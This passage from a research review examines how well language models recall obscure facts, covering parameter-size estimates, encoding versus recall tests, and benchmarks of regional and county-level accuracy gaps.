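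By contrast, when GPT-4.1 didn't correctly answer a question in the top three tiers, it gave a false answer 98% to 99% of the time instead of refusing. Li's rule never penalizes this. He also recalculated the scores with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer and used the fitted line to convert them into model sizes. GPT-4.1's implied size fell from 2.2 trillion parameters to 1.2 trillion, while that of Claude Opus 4.7, which often refuses, rose from 538 billion to 1.2 trillion.

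### Li's estimates of hidden sizes

The first version of the paper, from spring 2026, drew attention mainly for its estimate that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that this number depended on an undisclosed scoring step. That version subtracted points for wrong answers, so small models that guessed freely should have had negative scores on the hard tiers, but the code raised those scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This inflated small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to size, so a high score implied an enormous model. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4% of the set, as ambiguous or wrong. After correcting both problems, they estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

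In his reply, Li said he made the paper, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days, without any review, and that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. His July version drops the penalty and estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. These are still estimates from one author at one company, and they assume closed models follow the same line as open ones. They can't show how much of the gain between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came from size rather than better training text or fewer refusals. The open models, whose sizes are known, are a much firmer basis for judging the effect of size.

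### Newer models of the same size

If developers had learned to pack facts more efficiently, a new model would know more than an old one with the same number of parameters. To check, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*N*) + *c* × months,

so that *c* gives the points gained per month at a fixed size. It came out at 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. That is about one and a half points a year, and the data are consistent with no gain at all.

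Reasoning tests show a very different pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores at a fixed model size rose by about 2 points a month. Researchers have claimed that models' capability per parameter doubles roughly every three and a half months, which they call the densing law. If this law applied to Li's questions, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year. A small model can learn a better method and use it to solve many problems, but a founding year is useful for almost nothing except questions about that founding year, so each one takes up its own space.

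This is the paper's most robust result. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn it using the first version's data. They allowed each company its own baseline, removed the reference models and changed the scoring rule, and the gain stayed close to zero each time. They also point out that the densing law was never meant to cover recall of facts, so Li has found a limit to the law rather than refuted it. A gain of about four points a year, the top of his interval, would still add up over a decade.

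Individual models can differ widely even when the average is zero. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scores as well as the line predicts for a model with 1.5 trillion, while Hermes 3 has 405 billion and scores like a model with 22 billion. Li attributes these gaps to each company's choice of training text and to later training, which affects how readily a model refuses to answer. Choosing training text about one region might improve a model's knowledge of that region much more than the average for general-purpose models suggests, though Li's data don't test this.

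### The 2022 extrapolation

Accuracy still rises roughly with the logarithm of model size, the pattern behind Kandpal and colleagues' 2022 forecast, which called for at least a quadrillion parameters. The pattern now holds across models from many companies and up to 1.6 trillion parameters, about nine times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

The forecast remains untested, because Li asked different questions and had no human score for comparison. His results do suggest that models much smaller than the forecast sizes can learn many obscure facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about one six-hundredth of the smallest size in the forecast. With extra reasoning switched on, it answered 84% of tier 5, where a typical question is about the founding of a small town in Maine, and 46% of tier 6. But nearly all the Wikidata and researcher questions are about things recorded in a public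 database, and the subjects of Kandpal and colleagues' rare questions may have appeared more or less often than these in the training text.

BLOOM may also have been a poor guide to later models. Li's comparison by release date starts in September 2023, so it can't show whether models of a given size had already improved since BLOOM. If they had, the line drawn through the BLOOM results would overstate the size a newer model needs.

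## Whether rare facts are missing from a model or hard to recall

A model can answer a question wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but the question does not elicit it. Li's score, like most closed-book scores, does not distinguish these cases, but they call for different remedies. If the fact is missing, developers need a larger model or more documents that state the fact, or someone has to supply it with the question. If the fact is in the weights, further training in how to answer questions, or more computation before each answer, might be enough. Better recall could improve answers about many obscure subjects at once, without the need to collect new documents about each.

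### How WikiProfile separates the two cases

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact has ten questions, of which two test encoding, four test recall, and four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and filtered the questions. The researchers then inspected 237 facts on which several strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty.

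They tested 13 models with and without thinking, the text a model generates to work towards an answer before giving one. Each model answered each question eight times in each mode, and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

Suppose that an invented article describes the Kell Viaduct, a railway bridge near the village of Aldmoor, gives its opening date and number of arches, and then names its designer, Thomas Rennick. The first encoding test gives the model the article up to the designer's name and asks it to continue. The second gives the same passage but ends with a question about the designer. The recall questions leave out the passage. Two ask who designed the viaduct, and two ask which viaduct near Aldmoor Rennick designed. A model might score as follows:

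| Test | Correct out of 8, no thinking | Correct out of 8, with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 6 | not used |
| Passage, then question | 4 | not used |
| Who designed it? (article's wording) | 7 | 8 |
| Who designed it? (everyday wording) | 6 | 8 |
| Which viaduct? (article's wording) | 3 | 7 |
| Which viaduct? (everyday wording) | 2 | 6 |

The model has encoded the fact, because passing either passage test is enough. It can't recall the fact directly, because that requires passing all four recall questions and it fails two. With thinking it passes all four, so the fact goes into the class "recall with thinking".

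Different scores would put the fact in one of the other four classes. It would be "direct recall" if the model had passed all four questions without thinking, and "recall failure" if one question had stayed at 4 out of 8 even with thinking. It would be "inference without encoding" if the model had failed both passage tests but still answered correctly with thinking, and "encoding failure" if it had failed both passage tests and also answered incorrectly with thinking.

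### Most of the facts were in the weights

This table gives the share of facts in each class for six of the models:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% | 1.0% |
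| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but failed to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. In the Gemma family, the larger model had encoded far more facts than the smallest one but also had more than twice as many recall failures.

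The recall test is much stricter than the encoding test, which explains some of the gap between their results. GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of its encoded facts under the four-question rule, but 83% when only questions in the article's direction counted. Someone who asks who designed a bridge, but never which bridge a person designed, would therefore see about half as many failures as the 65% figure suggests.

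Reversed questions were harder for nearly all the models, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse. But when the models could choose from four answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble producing the answer. Multiple choice also lets a model eliminate wrong answers, so a correct choice is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than a correct answer produced without options.

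### The gap between popular and obscure pages

The researchers compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. The recall gap was also much larger than the encoding gap in nine of the other models. The three exceptions were the smallest Gemma models, which had not encoded many of the obscure facts.

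Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for the obscure group and 11.3 for the popular one. Together, these figures imply that even with thinking, the model had encoded but failed to recall about 16% of the obscure facts, while about 5.5% had failed the encoding test. By this measure, roughly three in four of the remaining failures on obscure pages were failures of recall.

The size of the contrast is less certain than its direction. Nearly every fact passed the lenient encoding test, so that test could show only a small gap. A reversed question about an obscure page also requires the model to produce the obscure name, which may make the recall test especially hard for those pages.

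### What thinking recovers

Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to use it had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues say in their summary of the work that it recovered only 5% to 15% of the facts that had failed the encoding test, though the paper at one point gives the upper figure as 20%.

The researchers consider three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is right by luck. It might let the model work out the fact from other facts, or it might help the model find what it has stored. More variety would make a model right occasionally but not consistently, and these models became more consistent. The Gemma models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, were more often right at least once but less often right most of the time. This suggests the benefit may depend on training a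 model to use thinking.

Calderon and colleagues favour the third explanation, because the questions need no chain of reasoning and thinking helped mostly with encoded facts. But the best models failed the encoding test on very few facts, only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the comparison group is very small. The model may also have encoded little else related to those facts, which would have left it less to reason from.

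### How far the Wikipedia result reaches

The benchmark provides little evidence about facts as rare as a county clerk's name. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so they could test small models too. Even the facts in the obscure group are about subjects with a Wikipedia article, and developers often train models on Wikipedia repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge that their facts are relatively prominent and that the findings may not hold elsewhere.

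The encoding test may also count facts that a model hasn't stored. In one example, the passage gives the name of the Scottish band Love and Money, its city, the year it formed and three of its members, and the model has to name the bassist, Bobby Paterson. A model that associates Paterson with musicians from Glasgow might supply his name without having stored the fact that he helped form this band. The researchers tried to exclude guessable answers, and the smallest Gemma model, which saw the same passages, passed the test for only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. A larger model could still make better use of the clues. Running the same test on facts first published after a model's training ended would show how often the clues alone are enough.

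Li tested thinking on facts chosen by a different method, including many that most models get wrong. Across 30 pairs, each comparing the same model with and without thinking, the average score rose by only 2.3 points. Scores rose in 18 pairs, and changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benefit was largest in tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared in tier 7, which holds the most obscure facts.

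These results conflict less than they seem to. Li's average includes easy questions that strong models already answer, and it counts refusals as failures. He attributes much of the decline in some models to the extra caution that thinking caused. Calderon and colleagues leave out refusals, and their figure of 40% to 65% covers only facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. With thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on tier 6 rose from 16.5% to 46.4%, a gain equal to about a third of what it had missed. Thinking evidently helped it recall some quite obscure facts, though this was the largest overall improvement among the 30 pairs.

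Tier 7 showed no benefit, as one would expect if the models had never stored most of those facts, although lucky guesses make its results hard to interpret. Models also seem to lose much of what they see only once, so a fact about a clerk who appears on one county web page is still more likely to be missing than hard to recall.

### When the model chooses what to say

A model may also know a fact and be able to recall it but not mention it. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski compared models' lists of everything they knew about each subject with statements from Wikipedia and other web pages. They measured precision, the share of the model's statements that the documents supported, and coverage, the share of the documents' statements that appeared in the model's list. None of the 20 models had more than 35% coverage. GPT-5.4 had the best balance, with 67% precision and 26% coverage.

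In a separate experiment with a different automated judge, Giordano and Razniewski grouped subjects by how many Wikidata statements each had:

| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Coverage | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Coverage | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
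| Llama 4 Scout | Coverage | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |

DeepSeek V3.2 had higher coverage and precision on popular subjects than on less popular ones. GPT-5.4 had higher coverage but lower precision on popular subjects, and popularity made little difference to Llama 4 Scout's results. The instructions may have affected these results by telling models to expect 50 to 100 facts about very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 about less popular ones. GPT-5.4's high precision on obscure subjects could therefore mean that it listed only its highest-confidence facts.

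More thinking hardly changed the results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it had a large effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which left 90 of 500 subjects blank at its lowest reasoning setting and 15 at its highest. Claude's coverage rose from 17% to 31%, while its precision fell from 71% to 54%. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the higher setting mainly lowered the model's threshold for stating facts. A gain from thinking can come partly from fewer refusals, and a test that asks for a list can't easily separate this from better recall.

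### Rare facts with conflicting accounts

Sources sometimes disagree about a fact, and a model may repeat only one version. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions that each have more than one documented answer. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. The researchers found the disagreements in web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text, then kept only those where authoritative public sources supported each account.

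Kimi K3, the best of the 32 models, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. It failed on the remaining 2.4%, giving neither account or including a wrong answer. Larger models did better, but mostly at finding a first account. From the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters to the one with 397 billion, the failure rate fell from 81% to 9%, the share of questions with only one account rose from 17% to 59%, and the share with both rose from 2% to 32%.

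A model that gives only one of two accounts may still have the other in its weights. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of giving both accounts by 14 percentage points, so the model could produce some of the accounts it had left out. In other cases, reasoning led a model to treat one account as the consensus and drop the other. How often an account appears in writing also seems to matter, since models were more likely to give both when more documents supported the less common one. However, Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public collection, not in each model's own training text.

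The low failure rates of the best-performing models suggest that many of these facts are not especially rare, as one would expect after a check that required authoritative sources. Results varied greatly by subject. Across all the models, many of them small, the average share of questions answered with both accounts was 38.7% for people, organisations and events, but 12.0% for government and civic affairs. Pan and colleagues suggest that details such as vote counts appear less often in training text than prominent people and events do.

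## How accuracy differs between countries and regions

People write more about some places than others, so two facts of the same kind, such as the unemployment rates of two countries, can appear in very different amounts of text. Several tests have asked language models similar questions about many countries, and the models generally made more errors about Africa than about North America and Europe. The reasons for this gap are less well established.

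### National statistics

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) ran the first large test of this kind, *WorldBench*. They asked 20 models released in 2023 for 11 statistics that the World Bank publishes for nearly every country, including population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person. Each model was asked 2,225 questions, covering about 200 countries for each statistic.

They measured error as

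|*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the model's figure and *b* is the World Bank's, averaged over three recent years. If a country has 50 million people and the model gives 40 million, the error is 0.2. If the model drops a zero and gives 5 million, the error is 0.9. Moayeri and colleagues left out replies that contained no usable number, so refusals did not count as errors.

The average error was 0.32 for North America, the same for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.35 for high-income countries and 0.48 for low-income ones. Many of the models tested were small, and all were superseded long ago. The best model had an average error of 0.19, but every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions.

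The error measure may produce part of the gap. It is relative, so a small absolute mistake counts as a large error when the true number is small. An answer of 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person for a country that emits 0.1 has an error of 0.5, while an answer of 14 tonnes for a country that emits 15 has an error of 0.07. Emissions were among the statistics that contributed most to the gaps. The measure has the opposite effect for maternal deaths, which are rare in rich countries, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

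The World Bank publishes the same table for rich and poor countries, and Moayeri and colleagues think many models had its data in their training text. If so, that text included the figures for poor countries at least once. Models probably recall the figures for rich countries better because other documents repeat them far more often. This would fit the link between document counts and recall, but the researchers did not count documents. They tested one model, from the company Cohere, with and without internet search. Search cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02, so the figures for poor countries were evidently available online.

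### Early tests of news claims and biographies

Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024), in *Global-Liar*, asked 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label news statements from six regions as true, false or unclear. On 300 statements from before the models' training cutoff, with "unclear" labels counted as wrong, average accuracy was 79% for the "Global North", which in this study included Asia-Pacific, and 65% for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. GPT-4's accuracy on statements from Africa fell from 64% in its March version to 48% in its June version. Much of this fall could reflect caution rather than lost knowledge, because across all regions the June version labelled 42 true statements unclear, up from 9. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) also found higher accuracy for the Global North.

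In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write biographies, in nine languages, of the people who led each country in 2015. Software split the biographies into single claims and checked them against English Wikipedia. Across the languages, claims about North American and European leaders were more accurate. This method can penalise a model for a true claim that the Wikipedia article leaves out, which is more likely when the article is short. If English Wikipedia has shorter articles about African leaders, some of the measured gap comes from the reference text.

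### Events in 22 countries

Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, tested models on events instead of statistics. They collected the news articles and other sources cited in Wikipedia's year-by-year lists of countries' notable events, covering 2015 to April 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, wrote questions from these sources. The 17,370 English questions cover 22 countries and a "World" category. For countries where English is not the main language, another 6,076 questions are translations into the main language.

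Nine models answered the test questions closed-book, and DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers. Its grades matched a human grader's on 88.5% of 200 sampled answers. Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 of the 22 countries than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, for places such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Recent events explain some of this gap. About 78% of the questions about the Congo concern 2023 or later, compared with 31% of those about the United States, and most of the models had learned little or nothing about that period. When Almeida and colleagues counted only events before 2023, accuracy for nine countries was still at least 20 points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. But that leaves only 31 English questions about the Congo and 34 about Papua New Guinea, so the results for individual countries are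 rough.

The researchers then calculated rank correlations between each country's average accuracy on events before 2023 and four national indicators, including the human development index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

| Indicator | Correlation, questions in English | Correlation, questions in national languages |
|---|---|---|
| Total economic output (GDP) | 0.73 | 0.77 |
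| Human development index | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Average years of schooling | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Population | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Models were more accurate about events in countries with larger economies, while a country's population made little difference. Accuracy was moderately linked to human development and schooling when the questions were in English, and strongly linked when they were in national languages.

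### The place and the language of the question

A low score for Ethiopia could mean that a model knows little about Ethiopia or that it is bad at Amharic, the country's main language in this test. TiEBe helps separate these explanations because it has the same questions in two languages. The gaps of up to 40 points appeared with English questions, so weakness in other languages can't have caused them.

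Translating the questions usually had little further effect. For 10 of the 16 countries with translated questions, the average change in accuracy was less than three points. Accuracy fell most in Amharic and Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea. Someone who asks about Ethiopia in Amharic therefore faces two disadvantages, because the model is weaker on both the events and the language.

This probably also explains why the correlations with human development and schooling were higher in national languages. Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea are among the less developed of the 22 countries, and two large falls can change a correlation considerably in so small a set.

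If a model can answer a question about an event in English but not in Amharic, translating the question into English first may be enough, but translation can't help if the model never learned about the event.

Some of the measured fall in accuracy may come from the test itself. DeepSeek-V3 translated the questions and graded the answers, and it may be worse at both in Amharic and Tok Pisin. A random sample of 200 questions from the full set would contain about two in those languages, too few to check its work. More frequent refusals were the main reason that Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had the largest overall fall outside English.

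### A 2026 test by continent

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests newer models on 9,045 questions in English. Each asks for a list of facts from a Wikipedia table, such as the films that won a particular South African award between 2017 and 2022. A model loses marks for leaving items out and for adding false ones. GPT-5.4 had the best score without extra reasoning, at 36.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score with it, at 60.7%.

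Models did best on questions about South America, North America and Europe, and worst on those about Africa and Asia. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that this gap persisted across model families and sizes. The questions are very unevenly spread, however, as these totals from their country list show:

| Continent | Questions | Main countries |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 7,049 | United States (all) |
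| Europe | 739 | Six western European countries (719) |
| Asia | 653 | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, United Arab Emirates (598) |
| Africa | 285 | Egypt and South Africa (240) |
| South America | 180 | Brazil (120) |
| Australasia | 139 | Australia (119) |

South America's high score is the least certain part of the ranking. It is based on 180 questions, and annotators chose popular subjects. In Global-Liar, Latin America was one of the weaker regions. The continents' questions also weren't matched by topic. Every model did much better on travel than on lifestyle questions, so a different mix of topics could change the order.

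The African result comes mostly from questions about Egypt and South Africa, with five questions about Ethiopia, three about Nigeria and none about the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These three countries are probably less well documented than Egypt and South Africa. If so, the result overstates how much models know about much of the continent.

Because the sample is uneven, the overall score also hides regional weaknesses. With 78% of the questions about the United States, a model that scored 30% on the African questions could fall to zero on them and lose only about one point overall. Two models with nearly identical overall scores could therefore differ greatly in accuracy on questions about a particular African city.

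### Thin descriptions and skewed judgements

Models also describe some places in less detail than others, a separate problem from stating false facts about them. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) asked five models for travel recommendations and short stories set in cities, towns and villages in 190 countries. They measured how distinctive the words were of each location (such as "dosa" for India), how many places the text named, and which emotions the stories expressed.

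Travel recommendations for Sub-Saharan Africa were 37% to 43% less distinctive than those for North America, depending on the model. Stories set in North America named about twice as many places as those set in Sub-Saharan Africa. Hardship appeared in 47% of the stories about Sub-Saharan Africa and 20% of those about North America.

These results are weak evidence about accuracy, because an itinerary full of invented restaurants with local-sounding names could score higher on distinctiveness than a dull but entirely correct one. Bhagat and colleagues tried to check whether the named places were close to the requested location, but found this too difficult, partly because a name such as "the Himalayas" covers a huge area.

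Other studies measure models' judgements. *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024) found that models rated poorer places lower on subjective qualities such as attractiveness, morality and intelligence. *The Silicon Gaze* (2026) also measured judgements, using 20.3 million comparisons put to GPT-4o-mini. Nobody can look up which of two cities has the more moral residents, so these ratings reveal a bias without showing whether the model lacks any facts. A model could correctly name every minister in a country and still misjudge which of them to trust because of where they live. Search might correct a wrong name without necessarily correcting that kind of bias.

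### The uneven geography of written sources

The most likely reason for the errors of fact is that people have written much more about some countries than others, especially in English. Wikipedia's lists of events give some idea of the difference. Almeida and colleagues collected these numbers of events for 2015 to 2025:

| Country | Events listed |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4,466 |
| United States | 3,843 |
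| Indonesia | 1,501 |
| New Zealand | 961 |
| India | 852 |
| Germany | 374 |
| Nigeria | 319 |
| Ethiopia | 206 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 185 |
| Papua New Guinea | 65 |

The United Kingdom and the United States account for 43% of the events across all 22 countries. Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Congo, the three most populous countries in Africa, together have 710 events, fewer than New Zealand, which has about five million people. Most other African countries fall into the lowest two categories on the researchers' coverage map.

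Wealth alone doesn't explain these counts. New Zealand has more than twice as many events as Germany, a far larger economy, and Indonesia has more than India and China combined. Language probably matters, and the habits of a few volunteer editors may too. The counts cover only one kind of Wikipedia page, so they may not reflect Wikipedia's overall coverage or the wider web.

Coverage of individual people can be even sparser. Shafayat and colleagues point out that many regional subjects, such as local politicians, have no English Wikipedia article. Their test used heads of state and government because almost every country has written about its leaders. The regional gaps in these studies therefore concern some of the best-documented facts about each country, and the studies do not measure how much wider the gaps are for a mayor or a district judge.

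Bhagat and colleagues come closest to testing the explanation directly. They counted how often each country's name appears in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and compared those counts with what the models wrote. For all five models, and for both travel recommendations and stories, distinctiveness correlated more strongly with mentions than with income per person. For GPT-4's travel recommendations, the correlations were 0.47 with mentions and 0.39 with income. Hardship in GPT-4's stories correlated more strongly with income (−0.54) than with mentions (−0.20). Less distinctive descriptions seem to be linked to a shortage of text, while the tone of the stories seems to be linked to poverty itself or the way people write about it.

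That evidence is limited because these models may not have been trained on the Pile, and because it measures distinctiveness rather than accuracy. A stronger test would count the documents supporting each answer in a model's own training text, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia, and then check whether questions about rich and poor countries are equally hard when they have the same number of supporting documents. None of these country studies did this.

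### What a correlation with income cannot show

A country's income is correlated with many other things that could affect a model's knowledge of it. Rich countries tend to have more newspapers, internet users and foreign correspondents, and better official records, and English is the main language in several of them. The correlation in TiEBe can't show which of these matters. It also can't show that making a country richer would improve a model's answers about it, or that developers deliberately favoured rich countries.

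The strength of the relationship between accuracy and economic output also depends on the test. Moayeri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between error and a country's total economic output, and −0.40 between error and output per worker. In TiEBe, Almeida and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between accuracy and total output. One reason for the difference may be that Moayeri and colleagues averaged separate correlations for each combination of model and statistic, each of which included the noise in single answers, whereas Almeida and colleagues first averaged nine models' results on many questions about each country. The two studies also used different sets of countries and kinds of fact.

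TiEBe's questions may not be equally difficult across countries. If Wikipedia lists only the Congo's most important events but includes many minor British ones, the average Congolese question concerns a more important event, and the test understates the gap in accuracy on equally important events. The test would overstate that gap if the articles cited for the Congo led to more obscure questions. TiEBe doesn't grade events by importance, so it can't rule out either possibility.

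National averages don't apply to every place within a country. A model may answer many questions about Lagos correctly but almost none about a village in northern Nigeria, and the same could be true of London and a village in Wales.

### Whether newer models narrow the gap

There is little evidence on whether regional gaps in accuracy change between model versions, because measuring this requires asking successive models the same questions and comparing the results by region. Global-Liar tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The difference in accuracy between the Global North and South narrowed from 17 to 11 points for GPT-3.5 and widened from 13 to 16 points for GPT-4. With 50 statements per region, changes of this size are hard to distinguish from chance.

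In TiEBe, GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than the older GPT-4o across all events but only 2 points higher on events before 2023. Most of the improvement was therefore on more recent events, and large regional gaps remained. Bhagat and colleagues found similar correlations with income in smaller and larger models from the same families.

The regional gap in ListQA persists among models from 2026, but Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran don't track how its size changes between model generations. Models could still do worst on Africa while coming much closer to their scores for Europe. The gap could also widen before it narrows, because if facts about poorly documented countries follow the S-shaped curve that Li described for obscure facts, larger models would improve on European facts first and catch up on African ones later. Researchers could measure the change directly by asking each new model the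 questions in *TiEBe* about events before 2023 and publishing the accuracy and refusal rate for each country.

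## How well models know counties, neighbourhoods and businesses

Two recent studies tested models on places within the United States. One used factual questions about counties, and the other used requests for restaurants in particular city neighbourhoods.

### County questions from the census, forums and newspapers

In *LOCALBENCH*, Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026) assembled 14,782 questions about 526 of the roughly 3,100 counties in the United States and put them to 11 models, two of which they also tested with web search. They drew 6,120 questions from the census and other official statistics, 4,000 from local Reddit forums, and 4,662 from local newspapers.

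The official statistics cover 34 measures for each of 180 counties. Half of the questions about them have a numerical answer, such as the average travel time to work in 2022 or the percentage of cropland that farmers fertilised. The other half compare two counties. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the forum and newspaper questions, following examples such as one about which city programme in Broomfield, Colorado, was in its contract phase in March 2024.

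A second model then filtered the forum and newspaper questions, and one of its rules excluded any that contained a person's name. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a model can name the county clerk, the sheriff or anyone else who holds power in a county.

For numerical questions, an answer within 2% of the official figure counted as correct. GPT-4o-mini graded the other answers, and its grades matched human ones in 96% of 200 sampled cases. These are the results for seven of the models:

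| Model | Non-numerical, correct | Numerical, correct | Numerical, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 7.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 15.5% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 7.1% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.3% | 6.6% | 77.0% |
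| Qwen3 8B | 22.9% | 3.1% | 75.2% |

The best scores were 56.8% on non-numerical questions and 15.5% on numerical ones, both with search. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

The non-numerical scores may overstate what models know, because a model can get about half of the comparison questions right by guessing which of two counties has the higher figure. If those questions count as non-numerical, they make up about a quarter of that group. Gao and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

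The numerical scores may come from a sample of 226 questions rather than the full 3,060. After rounding, every published numerical score and answer rate matches a whole number out of 226, which would be very unlikely if the models had been asked all 3,060. If the sample was 226, the best result was 35 correct answers, and GPT-4.1 without search got 14.

The benchmark can't show whether models know less about rural counties. Gao and colleagues give the number of questions about urban (6,823), suburban (4,166) and rural counties (3,793), but not the accuracy for each group. The benchmark also includes only counties with complete official statistics, an active local forum, or a newspaper in a collection of 313 news outlets. The researchers acknowledge that rural counties with little online presence are underrepresented.

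### What search added to the county scores

In Gao and colleagues' results, search improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. They report a gain of 13.6 points, but that figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, without it. The 5.3-point gain they report on numerical questions comes from the same mismatched comparison, and search did not improve Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on those questions.

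Search raised GPT-4.1's score on numerical questions by 9.3 points but lowered its score on non-numerical questions by 11.4. With search, the model left 7.1% of the non-numerical questions unanswered, up from none without search. Those unanswered questions explain at most 7.1 points of the drop, so the model must also have given wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly without search.

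With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro also left 8.3% of the non-numerical questions unanswered. It was right on 62% of those it answered, compared with 52.5% without search, when it answered every question. Some of that improvement may come from skipping the hardest questions.

Official statistics are usually in public tables that a search can find, which may explain why GPT-4.1 improved on numbers. Gao and colleagues say that search engines index many of their other sources poorly, including small local news outlets and forum threads. But they don't report which pages the searches returned, so their results can't show whether GPT-4.1 failed to find the right page or misread it.

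### Why models miss exact county figures

Gao and colleagues blame the low scores on "fundamental architectural limitations" of current models rather than a lack of training data or parameters. Part of their evidence is that larger Qwen3 models did little better than smaller ones. On non-numerical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 22.9%, and the four larger models, the largest of which has 235 billion parameters, all scored between 27% and 28%.

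This is weak evidence against the architecture. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o on non-numerical questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 points higher than Flash. Gao and colleagues describe no difference in basic design that would explain these gains.

The figures' rarity is a simpler explanation for the numerical failures. One question asks how many mining businesses without employees a county had per 1,000 residents in 2018. That number may appear in only one government table, and people have little reason to repeat it elsewhere. Few lifelong residents could give it to within 2%, and Gao and colleagues had no human score for comparison. To test whether the architecture is at fault, researchers would need to train a model on the figures many times and see whether it still failed to recall them.

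*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) provides evidence that models of the current design can store exact county figures. The researchers, from the Bank of England, gave open models the start of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and recorded the number that followed. Llama 3 8B gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For less common statistics, it kept giving the same few numbers for different counties.

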